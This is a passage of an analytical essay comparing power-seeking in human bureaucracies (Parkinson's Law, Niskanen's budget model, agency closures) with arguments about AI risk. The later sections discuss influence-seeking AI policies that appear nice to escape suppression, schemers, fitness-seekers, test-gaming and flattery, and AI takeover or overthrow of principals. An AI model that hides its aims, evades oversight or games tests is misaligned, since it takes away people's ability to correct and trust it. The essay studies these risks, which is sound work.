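The researchers also had no measure of the officers' desire for power. Rank in an army brings power as well as pay and prestige, so an officer trying to save his career may have wanted any of these. The battalion was also the most powerful security unit in the country, which could have attracted power-hungry officers of every ability. The best graduates mostly stayed away, but they had a safer route to high rank. The evidence therefore fits the career-pressure explanation well, but it does not show that the recruits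 cared little about power.

This refines Hayek's argument about totalitarian states. He expected officials who were willing to be cruel to advance, and the battalion did reward such officials. But their willingness need not have come from a cruel character. A largely merit-based promotion system left ordinary officers with cruel work as their best career option. An army could reduce this pressure by giving officers it passed over a decent job or pension, whatever their personalities.

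Scharpf and Gläßel have since extended the research in a book, *Making a Career in Dictatorship*, which they introduce in *The Secret Police Playbook*. In a University of Copenhagen article (2026), Scharpf says the same career logic applies to terrorist organizations, criminal networks and even companies. We can't test that claim with the Argentine data. Most companies don't ask employees to do anything comparable to secret police work, and employees who are passed over can usually look for work elsewhere, which was much harder for Argentine officers with poor grades and no advanced training.

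## Staffing, budget and survival records of government bureaus

The Argentine officers competed for a limited number of senior posts. A civil servant may be able to gain power without winning one, by getting more people to work under him. If enough officials do this, their bureau will grow even when it has no more work to do, much like the growth-obsessed companies in Paul Christiano's list.

### Parkinson's two mechanisms

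The best-known account of how this happens is *Parkinson's Law* (1955), a satire that the historian C. Northcote Parkinson wrote for *The Economist*. It imagines an official, A, who feels overworked. If he resigned, he would lose his pension, and if he shared the work with a colleague, B, he would have a rival for the next promotion. So he asks for two subordinates, C and D, because a single assistant would soon be almost his equal, while two will each behave for fear that the other will be promoted. When C complains of overwork in turn, A gets him two assistants and then has to do the same for D, so that seven people now do the work A used to do alone.

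The officials are all busy because they also make work for each other. A letter goes from E to F, who drafts a reply for C, who consults D, and so on. A finally changes the draft back to what he would have written alone. He also has to deal with one subordinate's leave and another's request for a transfer, so he leaves the office late.

A's preference for C and D over B is power-seeking in the sense used here, since B could have done the extra work. But officials can make work for one another without being ambitious, and Parkinson describes A as conscientious, so a bureau could grow for either reason.

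### What happened to the Admiralty's staff

Parkinson's main evidence came from the Admiralty, the department that ran the British navy. In his table, the number of capital ships in commission fell 68% between 1914 and 1928, from 62 to 20, while the number of Admiralty officials rose 78%, from 2,000 to 3,569. He wrote that the officials would have increased at the same rate if there had been no sailors at all.

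Parkinson's later date, 1928, appears to be wrong. Hansard (1924), the official record of the British Parliament, gives staff figures for 1 February 1924, and three of them match those in his 1928 column: 3,569 people at headquarters, 4,558 officials and clerks elsewhere, and 62,439 in all the Admiralty's outlying establishments. Hansard also gives the headquarters staff in July 1914 as 2,072, so it grew by 72% in less than ten years.

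Ministers' answers in Hansard (1920), Hansard (1922), Hansard (1925) and Hansard's *Personnel and Admiralty Staff* give the number of headquarters staff on several other dates.

| Date | Admiralty headquarters staff |
|---|---|
| July 1914 | 2,072 |
| November 1918 | 10,637 |
| May 1920 | 6,472 |
| February 1922 | 4,411 |
| February 1924 | 3,569 |
| October 1925 | 3,328 |
| October 1927 | 3,195 |

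The Admiralty, Parkinson's main example, grew enormously during the First World War and then shrank for years, halving its staff between May 1920 and October 1927. This contradicts his claim that any department not at war grows by between 5.17% and 6.56% a year, however much work it has.

Parkinson also emphasized that the Admiralty and the Colonial Office had grown at nearly the same rate, a little under 6% a year. The rates match only because he used a wrong date for the Admiralty. With the correct dates, the Admiralty grew each year by an average of about 7.5% of its 1914 total up to 1924, or about 4% up to 1927. His formula for staff growth also adds years to working hours, so he may not have expected anyone to check his arithmetic.

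Even so, part of his observation holds up. In October 1927 the Admiralty had 54% more headquarters staff than in 1914, while the navy had 30% fewer people.

### Other reasons for the larger staff

The Admiralty's minister, the First Lord, gave its own explanation in 1925. He said nearly every section had been understaffed in 1914, when officials accepted constant overwork because of the naval race with Germany. The navy had since switched from coal, which it could buy through the ordinary coal trade, to oil, which needed its own fuelling stations and tankers. The list of naval stores had grown from about 33,000 items to 76,000. Parliament had also created new duties.

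According to the statement, the largest department, which handled pay and accounts, had 667 staff, 243 more than before the war. Of the additional staff, 97 dealt with a new marriage allowance and with paying sailors' families weekly instead of monthly, and 44 issued war medals and prize money. Only the work on war medals would eventually end, and none of these tasks depended much on the number of battleships.

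The 1924 figure also included staff doing temporary work. Hansard reports that about 250 were still dealing with matters left over from the war that March, and 65 draughtsmen and others were on loan from the dockyards to help design new cruisers. Without these two groups, the increase since 1914 would have been 57%.

Some of the Admiralty's reasons, though, resemble Parkinson's argument. The First Lord said that a bigger naval staff required more civilian staff in other departments. Closer Treasury control meant more letters and discussions. The staff also occupied more buildings, which needed more messengers and cleaners.

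An organization that wants to keep its staff will find reasons for having them, so an outside opinion would help, but the available one is mixed. Hansard (1928) reports that a parliamentary committee on spending called comparisons between staff numbers and naval personnel misleading. But the Ashburton Guardian's *British Admiralty* (1928) reports that such a committee also thought the Admiralty could cut its staff substantially without making the navy less efficient. Both views could be right if much of the new work was real but some of the staff were unnecessary.

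Parkinson measured the Colonial Office's work by the size of the empire. The office grew from 372 officials in 1935 to 1,661 in 1954, when Britain was giving up territory. But a colony negotiating its independence could easily need more attention from London than one where nothing is changing, so the loss of territory doesn't show that the office had less work.

Administrators may also multiply because managers protect favored subordinates. McKee and Wintrobe (1993), in *The Decline of Organizations and the Rise of Administrators*, argue that when an organization declines, managers promote some front-line workers with whom they have built up good relations into administrative jobs to save them from dismissal. They report evidence of this in public education and the steel industry. If they are right, a growing head office in a shrinking organization may be a sign of loyalty between bosses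 and subordinates, and private companies are prone to it too.

### When promotions make a bureau grow

Klimek, Hanel and Thurner (2008), in *Parkinson's Law Quantified*, turned Parkinson's story into equations to find out when it leads to growth. In their model, everyone starts as a subordinate, and each promotion comes with new subordinates for the person promoted. Each year the staff multiplies by

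$$\lambda = \bigl(1-\gamma+(r-1)p\bigr)(1-q)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the share of staff who quit in a year, $p$ is a subordinate's chance of promotion, $r$ is the number of new subordinates each promotion brings, and $q$ is the share of subordinates who reach retirement age. The formula contains $r-1$ because a promotion removes one person from the junior ranks and adds $r$. The bureau grows if $\lambda$ is above 1 and shrinks if $\lambda$ is below 1.

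Parkinson insisted that an official must have two assistants, and whether a bureau grows or shrinks can depend on that number. Suppose that each year 1% of staff quit and 5% of subordinates are promoted, and that a full career lasts 40 years. If each promotion brings two new subordinates, the bureau grows by about 3.8% a year and doubles in less than 20 years. With only one, it shrinks by about 2% a year.

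The bureau in this model grows even if nobody in it is unusually ambitious, as long as everyone follows the custom of giving each promoted official a team. But the model includes nobody who has to pay the salaries. Someone who controls the money could stop the growth by allowing fewer promotions or by giving each promoted official an existing team. Klimek and colleagues also took their evidence of growth, including the Admiralty figures, from Parkinson.

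### Niskanen's budget-maximizing bureau

William Niskanen, an economist who had worked in the US Defense Department, assumed in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971) that the head of a bureau wants the largest possible budget, because pay, reputation and power tend to come with it. The bureau gets its money from a legislature, which cares about what the bureau produces but does not know how much that costs to produce.

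Let $Q$ be the bureau's output, such as miles of road inspected. The most that the legislature would pay for it is $aQ - bQ^2$, where the minus sign means that each extra mile is worth less than the one before. The lowest possible cost is $cQ + dQ^2$, so each extra mile costs more. An efficient bureau would stop when one more mile costs as much as it is worth:

$$a - 2bQ = c + 2dQ, \quad\text{so}\quad Q = \frac{a-c}{2(b+d)}$$

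Niskanen's bureau goes further. It offers the legislature a large output for a large budget, take it or leave it, and the legislature accepts anything that is no worse than having no bureau. The bureau can therefore expand until its cost uses up everything the legislature would pay:

$$aQ - bQ^2 = cQ + dQ^2, \quad\text{so}\quad Q = \frac{a-c}{b+d}$$

That is twice the efficient output. With $a = 100$, $c = 20$ and $b = d = 1$, the bureau inspects 40 miles instead of 20. The last mile costs about 100 and is worth about 20. The early miles are worth more than they cost, but the bureau uses up that entire surplus on later miles that cost more than they are worth.

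The doubling holds only while money limits the bureau. If $d$ were 0.5, the bureau could afford about 53 miles, but the legislature would pay the most, 2,500, for 50 miles, so the bureau would stop there. Those 50 miles would cost only 2,250, leaving the bureau 250 to waste.

### Legislatures that bargain and officials who prefer small offices

In Niskanen's model, the bureau has nearly all the bargaining power because it knows how much the legislature would pay, while the legislature doesn't know the true cost and can't make a counter-offer. Gary Miller and Terry Moe objected in 1983 that legislators can use the same tactics. For example, they can hide how much of the service they want and make the bureau state its prices first. If the bureau then asks too much, it risks the legislature buying very little.

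Suppose instead that the legislature in the example will reject any offer that leaves it with less than half of the largest possible gain.

| Case | Output | Most the legislature would pay | Lowest possible cost | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient output | 20 | 1,600 | 800 | 800 |
| Legislature holds out for half the gain | 34 | 2,249 | 1,849 | 400 |
| Niskanen's bureau | 40 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 0 |

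The bureau still produces too much, but the public keeps half the benefit. So the result depends on the legislature as well as on the officials' wish for a bigger budget. The same officials could run a bloated bureau under a passive legislature and a fairly lean one under a tough one. This agrees with Christiano's condition about suppression.

Niskanen later revised his view of what officials want, writing in 1991 that they probably care more about their *discretionary* budget, the money left after paying the lowest possible cost of the work. In the table, the difference between the budget and the minimum cost is largest at the efficient output of 20 miles. A bureau that could keep the difference would inspect 20 miles, charge 1,600 for work that costs 800, and spend the rest on comfortable offices or surplus staff. Someone who looked only at the bureau's output would not see the waste.

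Patrick Dunleavy, a British political scientist, doubted that senior officials want big budgets. In *Democracy, Bureaucracy and Public Choice* (1991), he argued that they gain little from most of the money that passes through their departments. A pensions department has an enormous budget, but nearly all of it goes to pensioners, and doubling the pension would hardly affect the person in charge. Dunleavy thought that senior officials would rather work in a small office near the minister, with interesting problems and clever colleagues, and would gladly hand routine work to a separate agency or a contractor.

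On this view, an ambitious official could make his own office smaller, because someone who advises the minister on which hospitals to close may have more power than someone who manages 5,000 clerks. Staff and budget figures would be a poor guide to power-seeking, since they don't reflect influence gained by getting closer to decision-makers.

André Blais and Stéphane Dion collected tests of Niskanen's theory in *The Budget-Maximizing Bureaucrat* (1991). The tests generally found that bureaus do ask for more money than they have, but found only weak evidence that officials whose bureaus grow get better pay or faster promotion. This weakens Niskanen's explanation of the requests. Officials may ask for more because they believe in their work, or because they expect the legislature to cut whatever they ask for. Haeffele and Hobson add that agencies tend to spend everything they have because they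 fear a smaller budget next year.

### How long agencies last

A bureau that wastes money may still disappear if someone can close it. Many political scientists used to think that bureaus almost never close. Kaufman (1976), in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?*, tested this belief by comparing the American agencies that existed in 1923 with those in 1973. According to Lewis's (2002) summary in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, only 27 of 421 agencies had ended.

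That figure, about 6%, makes agencies look safer than they were. Most of the 421 were new agencies that Kaufman included because they were alive in 1973, so none of them could be counted as deaths. Of the 175 that existed in 1923, 27 had died by 1973, or 15%. Lewis points out that the comparison also leaves out every agency that the government created after 1923 and closed before 1973. It covers only agencies inside the main executive departments, which may be more durable than others.

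Lewis instead listed 426 agencies that the US government created between 1946 and 1997, and found that 251 no longer existed at the end of 1997. He gives this as 62%, but 251 out of 426 is 59%, the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*. The agencies in his data existed for a combined 6,550 years, so about 3.8% of existing agencies ended in an average year, compared with about 0.3% among Kaufman's 175 agencies.

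Much of this gap probably comes from what Lewis counted as an ending. He counted an agency as ended if the government abolished it along with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions had all changed. In the second case, its staff and some of its work might continue elsewhere. For example, when Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it gave the commission's remaining functions to a new board in the Department of Transportation. Lewis did not count agencies that had only changed their names or moved intact into a larger agency. His result shows that agencies often lose their separate identity, but not that the government stops doing their work.

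Comparisons with business have the same difficulty, because a firm going bankrupt is not equivalent to Congress reorganizing an agency. Glor (2013) reviewed 33 studies of how often organizations die and expected private firms to have the highest rate. Instead, the US federal government had the highest average rate, followed by private firms.

### Who closes agencies, and which ones

Lewis attributes the closures to politics, arguing that people who opposed an agency's creation try to end it once they gain power. In his analysis, an agency was about 67% more likely to end in a given year if the president came from a different party than the president in office when the agency began. Agencies that Congress created by law were about half as likely to end as those the executive set up on its own.

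The risk rose most when control of the government changed completely. By Lewis's coefficients, an agency created while one party held both the presidency and the House of Representatives was about 2.8 times as likely to end in a year when the other party held both as in a year when its own party still did:

$$e^{-0.14\,+\,0.41\,+\,0.75} = e^{1.02} \approx 2.8$$

The three numbers are the effects of an opposing House majority, an opposing president, and both together under unified control. Lewis reports a larger increase, 236%, which also includes the effect of unified control itself.

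Closure is a real check on bureaus, but it isn't aimed at those that seek power. Lewis describes how the Eisenhower administration closed the Bureau of Agricultural Economics and moved its functions to other agencies. The bureau had annoyed members of Congress with its predictions about cotton prices, and Southern conservatives with a survey that touched on race in Mississippi. An agency that cared only about its own survival would have avoided this research.

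If growth protected bureaus from closure, selection would make growing bureaus more common even if few officials wanted to expand. Lewis's data offer a limited test. As a sign of size, he recorded whether an agency had its own line in the federal budget. Agencies that did were 13% less likely to end in a given year, but the margin of error runs from about a third less likely to 12% more likely. The size of an agency's budget when it was created also made no clear difference. Size alone therefore gave agencies no obvious protection, but growth may still have done so, because neither measure shows whether agencies became safer as they grew.

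Age may not protect bureaus either. The economist Anthony Downs wrote in 1967 that older bureaus are less likely to die, but *Political Learning from Rare Events*, which studies agencies from the same period as Lewis's, finds that the risk does not simply fall with age. Its explanation is that politicians close an agency only after they have had time to learn how it performs. Its model also predicts that governments with large deficits will close fewer agencies, because closing one costs money at first.

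Outside allies seem to help agencies survive. *Policy Networks and the US Congressional Efforts to Terminate Four…* (2012) compares four agencies that Congress tried to abolish in the 1980s and 1990s. Congress closed three of them, the Civil Aeronautics Board, the Interstate Commerce Commission and the Office of Technology Assessment. The National Endowment for the Arts survived, which the article attributes to an active network of supporters. An official who wants his agency to last might therefore do better to build outside support than to add staff. Four cases are too few to separate the effect of supporters from other differences between the agencies, such as how much their work was still needed.

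### The March of Dimes after polio

An organization can also lose its purpose by succeeding. President Franklin Roosevelt founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, later known as the March of Dimes, in 1938 to fight polio. It paid for much of the research behind Jonas Salk's vaccine, which a large trial showed to be effective in 1955. Within a few years polio was becoming rare in the United States. In 1958 the foundation turned to birth defects, and later to premature birth.

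The foundation's move from polio to a new cause fits Robert Michels's account of organizations that come to value their own survival, and its employees had a reason to want the move. But the foundation also had thousands of experienced volunteers and a proven way of raising money for medical research, and giving these up would have been wasteful if another disease needed them. Its leaders announced the change openly, and donors who cared only about polio could stop giving. A tax-funded bureau faces less pressure of this kind, because taxpayers can't withdraw their money when the bureau's purpose changes.

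The case is famous partly because the foundation survived, so it can't show how common it is for organizations to find new purposes.

### Federal employment in the United States

If bureaus grew as Parkinson described, a large government should show clear growth over a long period. *Parkinson's Law revisited* (Porter, 1980) reports that the United States federal government had about 1,000 employees in 1790, over 150,000 civilian employees in 1891 and over 2.8 million in 1979. The workforce grew about 5% a year in the first century, close to Parkinson's rate, and a little over 3% a year after that.

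The federal workforce almost stopped growing after 1979. It had 2.8 million civilian employees that year, and at the start of 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 3 million, including postal workers. At Parkinson's rate of 5¾% a year, it would have reached about 35 million. The country's population grew by about half over the same period, so the federal workforce shrank considerably relative to the people it served.

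Unlike the staff count, federal spending roughly tripled between 1979 and 2024, after inflation. Niskanen's defenders could point out that his theory was about budgets, and that agencies can expand by hiring contractors, who don't appear in the staff count. But much of the increase went on pensions, health care and interest on the national debt, and Dunleavy would say that such money gives officials little. Elected politicians also made most of the decisions behind the increase.

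The government also cut staff quickly in 2025. By November, the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 270,000 fewer federal employees than in January, a fall of about 9%, and the number fell further in early 2026. The administration also shut down the US Agency for International Development, which had existed since 1961, and moved its remaining programmes to the State Department. This closely fits Lewis's findings, since a Democratic president created the agency when Democrats controlled Congress and a Republican president closed it when Republicans did.

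So an outside authority can shrink bureaus, including old ones, and officials' wish to keep their subordinates did not prevent the cuts. The speed of the cuts is weak evidence about whether the agencies had been too big, since a president can dismiss useful staff as easily as useless ones.

More than 150,000 of the people who left in 2025 accepted an offer to resign in return for several months of paid leave. Such an offer appeals most to people who are close to retirement or can easily find other work, and least to those who have few alternatives or badly want to keep their posts. This is another example of the retention route, but we can't tell from the staff totals whether the people who stayed were more interested in power than those who left, or more committed to the work.

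## What AI researchers have argued from human organizations

Paul Christiano illustrates an argument about machine learning with corrupt bureaucrats and growth-obsessed companies. Some AI researchers find the record of human organizations reassuring, and others see it as a warning. Both sides rely on assumptions about how organizations work, and research on people, factions and bureaus supports some of those assumptions better than others.

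### Why an influence-seeker would score well

In machine learning, a *policy* is a rule that turns situations into actions. Christiano's argument in *What failure looks like* has roughly five steps:

1. Training tries a huge number of policies, and refines and keeps those that score well on the training objective.
2. As the technology improves, some policies will understand the world well enough to pursue goals in it.
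3. A policy that seeks influence will score well, because scoring well is a good way to get influence.
4. If people then give more influence to systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best strategy for an influence-seeker.
5. People can suppress influence-seekers only while they understand more than the influence-seekers do.

This argument requires only that influence-seekers score as well as systems that simply aim to do the job. Suppose, using invented numbers, that training tries 1,000 policies, of which 970 are muddled, 20 seek influence and 10 pursue the goal the engineers intended. If training keeps only the 30 competent ones, the influence-seekers' share rises from 2% to 67%, even though they scored no better than the other ten. They end up in the majority because they outnumbered those ten from the start, much as an office can fill with ruthless people because more of them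 apply.

Christiano writes that he doesn't know how often training would come across influence-seeking policies. He worries because influence would be useful for many different goals, while the intended goal is a narrow target. Training changes successful policies gradually, so a system might already be doing roughly the right thing before it is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. But later, a slightly stronger tendency to seek influence could raise its score as much as a slightly better grasp of the intended goal. He finds it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if engineers tried hard to prevent it.

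In the discussion under *What failure looks like*, John Maxwell described an AI system that played a boat-racing game and kept collecting power-ups instead of finishing the race. He asked why the system hadn't finished the race to fool the engineers, if scoring well on what they really wanted was the best route to influence. Christiano replied that he was more worried that influence-seeking would emerge inside a system through selection, starting from random variation, than that a system with a goal would work out that influence would help achieve it. Another commenter, Vlad Mikulik, added that a system may pursue a different goal from the one it is scored on in training. In the same way, a firm that promotes people for their sales may promote someone who cares about sales only because they lead to promotion.

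Jan Kulveit suggested in the same discussion that influence-seeking might take more computation than straightforward behaviour. Training that penalizes computation could then partly suppress it. In the example above, even a small penalty could break the tie in favour of the ten policies that the engineers wanted.

Research on people partly supports the idea that influence-seekers perform well. Self-restrained managers with a need for power tended to rise further in some jobs at AT&T. Disagreeable graduates did not gain a similar advantage in Anderson and colleagues' studies, apparently because they were less generous to colleagues. But this is little reassurance about the influence-seeking AI that Christiano describes, which would be generous whenever that helped it gain influence.

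His warning about seeming nice has some support too. In the Amsterdam experiment, narcissistic leaders impressed their groups despite worse results. Surveys suggest that such impressions fade as people get to know each other, but an AI system that understood what its judges wanted could keep seeming nice for as long as that was useful.

### Whether the suppressor has to know more

Christiano calls efforts to suppress influence-seekers "immune systems". Once influence-seekers can outthink an immune system, he argues, they can avoid detection and perhaps take it over. If AI systems become more sophisticated than people, the immune system will have to be automated, and it will then be subject to the same pressure towards influence-seeking. Stalin similarly turned a post meant partly for supervising the Soviet party's staff into a source of his own power.

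But people can sometimes restrain others who know more than they do. Miller and Moe showed that a legislature can bargain with a bureau even when the bureau knows more about costs. The officials who cut the US federal workforce in 2025 didn't need to know more about each agency's work than its staff did.

These suppressors controlled money that the bureaus needed. Christiano's condition therefore seems too strict for organizations, where a suppressor needs either better understanding or control over something essential. But that control has to keep working. In one of Christiano's examples, military leaders issue an order and find that their automated forces ignore it.

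Katja Grace also doubts that greater intelligence outweighs other advantages. In AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), she notes that people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average intelligence, and that elected representatives are only slightly smarter than average. She rejects the objection that people are too similar in ability for this to be strong evidence about AI, pointing out that the gap between the best and worst human chess players is large. However, her examples come from societies where clever people also need allies and money, whereas an AI system might be able to replace allies with copies of itself.

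### Firms, governments and rivals

Tobias Baumann objected that others usually keep influence-seeking people and companies in check. He concluded that these were perennial problems that advanced AI could make better or worse. Christiano's reply dealt mainly with another part of Baumann's comment, about goals that are hard to measure, and didn't discuss companies.

Grace develops a similar objection in more detail. She takes the usual argument that AI could cause a catastrophe and replaces the AI systems with corporations. Corporations pursue goals, and nobody knows how to give them goals that exactly match human welfare. They can also do far more than any individual can. By the same reasoning, corporations should end up controlling the future, yet few people think they threaten humanity's survival. So the argument is either wrong or missing a reason why corporations are safer than AI. Grace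 suggests that the people in corporations might restrain them, or that corporations might not be smart or coherent enough to be as dangerous. She still considers the risk from AI a reasonable concern.

*Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, a reply to Grace, argues that she chose the wrong organizations. The American and Chinese governments are far more powerful than any company. Governments have built nuclear arsenals and apparently come close to using them, and some have seized enormous power with disastrous results. Companies might have done the same if governments had let them. But no government has ever ruled everyone, and none seems to last forever, so this record doesn't clearly support either side.

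The reply shows that Baumann's and Grace's reassurances both depend on someone more powerful being able to restrain the influence-seeker. Courts and regulators can restrain a company, and presidents and Congress often close American agencies. Nobody outside the Soviet party had comparable power over Stalin. Companies are therefore a reasonable comparison only for AI systems that people can still switch off.

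Richard Ngo suggested that influence-seekers might restrain each other even with nobody above them. In Christiano's *What failure looks like*, influence-seekers mostly cooperate with people until society could no longer recover if many automated systems failed together. They then care more about controlling the aftermath of such a catastrophe than about cooperating, so they stop behaving as intended. Ngo replied in the comments that those with the most influence also have the most to lose from such a catastrophe, which gives them reason to police one another. He wrote that the world might not recover if every national leader launched a coup at once, but that this doesn't make it likely, because the leaders have no strong way to coordinate.

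Wei Dai answered that such a failure doesn't require strong coordination. In China's warlord era, many military commanders seized power for themselves around the same time. He thought today's leaders, especially in rich democracies, refrain from coups mainly because they wouldn't gain anything they wanted.

Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin's model of coalitions gives Ngo's argument some support, but its members spare each other only because they fear being next. Such mutual policing works only if somebody can still punish the first to defect. The Chinese commanders had less reason for restraint after President Yuan Shikai died in 1916, because the central government was too weak to punish generals who had their own troops. Each could break away without waiting for the others to agree.

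Ngo thought a coordinated takeover would be difficult if each AI system had about as much power as a company, but fairly easy if each had as much as a country. He later became less confident in Christiano's scenario because he found it too vague about what the failing systems would do.

### Hanson and the economics of agents

The economist Robin Hanson based his reassurance on the large body of economic research on delegation. In this research, the person who delegates a task is the *principal* and the person who does it is the *agent*. An agent whose work is hard to monitor can often earn more than he would need to be paid if the principal could see everything. The extra is called an *agency rent*. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Hanson (2019) argues that Christiano's fear amounts to expecting enormous agency rents and losses, and says he knows of nothing in this research that supports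 that expectation.

A simple model shows where these rents come from. An owner hires an agent to do a job that is worth 100 to her and costs him 10 in effort. She can't watch him work, so she inspects the result and pays a bonus, $w$, if it passes. Honest work passes 80% of the time. Idle work is worthless to her but passes with probability $q$. The agent has no money to pay a fine, so he will work only if

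$$0.8w - 10 \ge qw, \quad\text{so}\quad w \ge \frac{10}{0.8-q}$$

At the lowest bonus that makes him work, his rent is his expected pay minus the cost of his effort:

$$0.8w - 10 = \frac{10q}{0.8-q}$$

| Chance that idle work passes | Bonus | Agent's expected pay | Agent's rent | Owner's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12.5 | 10 | 0 | 90 |
| 40% | 25 | 20 | 10 | 80 |
| 60% | 50 | 40 | 30 | 60 |
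| 70% | 100 | 80 | 70 | 20 |

At 75%, the owner would have to pay 160 on average for work worth 100, so she wouldn't hire him.

Hanson points out that economists typically model agents as perfectly rational and still find only modest rents. He imagines a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs help managing a kingdom, and doubts that more capable advisers would on average leave the child worse off. He also expects rents and losses to grow roughly in proportion to the activity, so if AI doubles what people get done, they would lose about twice as much to agency problems but still gain overall.

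In the model above, a cleverer agent is a problem only if his cleverness helps him pass inspection when he shirks. His rent then rises steeply, but on average the owner never does worse than if she had hired nobody, because the worst he can do is shirk. The model rules out a disaster by assuming he can't steal her property.

Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examined how far this research applies in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020). They asked Christiano whether his scenario implied extremely high rents, and he said he didn't think it did. AI systems could earn ordinary rents, accumulate wealth and influence over time, and only later use them against people. The research covers how much an agent can extract, but not what the agent does with it afterwards. Hanson had accepted that AI systems might save what they earn and eventually own most capital, but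 he treated this as a separate, familiar worry. Hanson and Christiano therefore disagree less about rents than Hanson's post suggests.

Carlier and Davidson also considered scenarios in which an AI system does something catastrophic that its designers hadn't foreseen. Most agency models can't show whether such surprises are likely, because they assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent. Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent, though a commenter noted that their review doesn't describe how they searched. They thought new models could help estimate the rents of AI agents. These rents would be higher when monitoring is harder and tasks are more complex, but competition could lower them, since copying an AI system is much easier than training another worker.

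Hanson replied that he hadn't called the research strong evidence against Christiano, and had only said that anyone who thinks AI is radically different has to argue for it. In his original post, he went a little further, writing that Christiano's fear "doesn't fit" the research. He also objected that critics can accuse any economic theory of depending on its assumptions. That is true, but Carlier and Davidson make the more specific objection that the usual assumptions rule out the event in dispute.

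### Agents who overthrow their principals

Stuart Armstrong answered Hanson with historical examples of child rulers in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if* (2019). Edward V of England was twelve in 1483 when his protector took the throne as Richard III, and Edward was probably killed. Athitayawong, the ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya in what is now Thailand, lost his throne to his main administrator after 36 days. Armstrong also cites China's Guangxu Emperor, whom the Empress Dowager Cixi put under house arrest, although he was 27 by then. Armstrong argues that economists study situations in which strong institutions punish serious betrayal, and that Hanson's argument therefore depends on institutions being able to punish betrayal by powerful AI systems.

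A list of deposed child rulers leaves out those who kept their thrones, so it has the same weakness as a list of famous tyrants. One commenter noted that the useful comparison is whether advisers overthrow child rulers more often than adult ones. If they don't, that would be some evidence that a gap in ability doesn't make betrayal more likely. But Armstrong's point about institutions doesn't depend on the rulers' ages. Coups also brought down most of the authoritarian rulers in the count that Egorov and Sonin cite, and few of those rulers were children.

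Carlier and Davidson think contracts with AI systems should remain enforceable while the systems are about as smart as people, or if other powerful AI systems do the enforcing. They add that people would stop using AI systems that they could no longer hold to a contract. That assumes people would notice in time and be able to stop, which is part of what Christiano disputes.

Other researchers have used the same economics and agree with Hanson that AI poses an agency problem, but not that the problem is therefore mild. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares a training objective to a contract that can't cover every situation. Phelps and Ranson (2023), in a study described in a comment under Hanson's post, found that shopping agents built on the now outdated models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sometimes overrode what their principals wanted. *Multi-agent systems should be treated as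 principal-agent problems* (2026) argues that AI agents may not act in their principals' interests, because monitoring them is costly and their objectives can differ.

### Competition among AI systems and the need for people

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Dan Hendrycks (2023) extends the worry from training to the market. He argues that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection: AI systems differ, developers base new versions on old ones, and some versions spread more than others. In his account, companies and governments that want to beat their rivals will choose the most effective systems, which he expects to be deceptive and power-seeking. He compares them to companies that succeed in a competitive market while polluting or treating their workers badly.

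His main reason is that scruples limit options. A system told never to break the law can't take a profitable illegal opportunity, while one told not to get caught can. Suppose that breaking a rule brings a gain of $g$, the chance of getting caught is $p$ and the penalty is $F$. On average, breaking the rule pays only if

$$g > pF$$

If misconduct would gain $1 million and the penalty is $20 million, it pays only when the chance of getting caught is below 5%. The advantage of unscrupulous systems therefore depends on enforcement, as does Hanson's reassurance.

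Hendrycks also uses "selfish" very broadly, to mean behaviour that spreads a system at others' expense, whatever its intentions. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws on his argument, calls a system selfish if it automates a task and leaves many people jobless. Systems that are selfish in this sense will probably spread, since employers want cheaper labour. That doesn't mean deceptive systems will spread too, because an employer may not want to buy a system that deceives him. But he may not be able to tell that it does, and Benson and colleagues' study of sales firms shows that selectors can keep favouring an easily measured quality even when it leads to worse managers.

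In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a danger that doesn't require any AI system to seek power. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do this work more cheaply, institutions will have less reason to look after people's interests, and voting and consumer choice may not make up for this lost incentive. Wealth that no longer depends on workers could also buy influence over governments, which would weaken people's remaining control.

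This argument assumes that leaders treat people better when they need them. The case of the German Social Democrats shows that being needed is not enough. The party's officials depended on members for votes but, in Michels's account, largely escaped their control. Governments funded by oil revenue are a more direct comparison, because they depend less on taxpayers. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries with more oil wealth tend to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who followed countries over a longer period, disputed in 2011 that oil was the cause. The assumption is plausible, but the historical evidence for it is mixed.

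### The behavioral selection model

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris's *behavioral selection model* (2025) is the most explicit recent account of what training selects for. It treats an AI system as a collection of "cognitive patterns" that drive its behaviour. A pattern is more likely to survive training if its actions cause training to keep it. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, presents this as a causal diagram that runs from a pattern's actions to its influence once the system is deployed.

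Three kinds of pattern do well by this standard. *Fitness-seekers* want to be selected, or want something closely tied to selection, such as a high score. *Schemers* want influence after training because it would help them with some other long-term goal. *Kludges* are bundles of narrower aims that happened to score well in training, such as flattering users or writing a program that only produces the answers a test expects.

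At their best, all three behave identically in training, so researchers can't distinguish them by their scores. An office could likewise have three equally successful officials: one who loves promotion, one who wants a high post so that he can carry out a private plan, and one who has picked up habits that the boss rewards. Once they run the department, only the second has a reason to use it for the plan. Christiano's influence-seeker is closest to a schemer. Under the model, an influence-seeker can score well, as he claims, but two other kinds of system can score just as well.

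Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes another variety, which wants influence after training as an end in itself and would accept a lower score to get it. It more closely resembles a person who wants power for its own sake.

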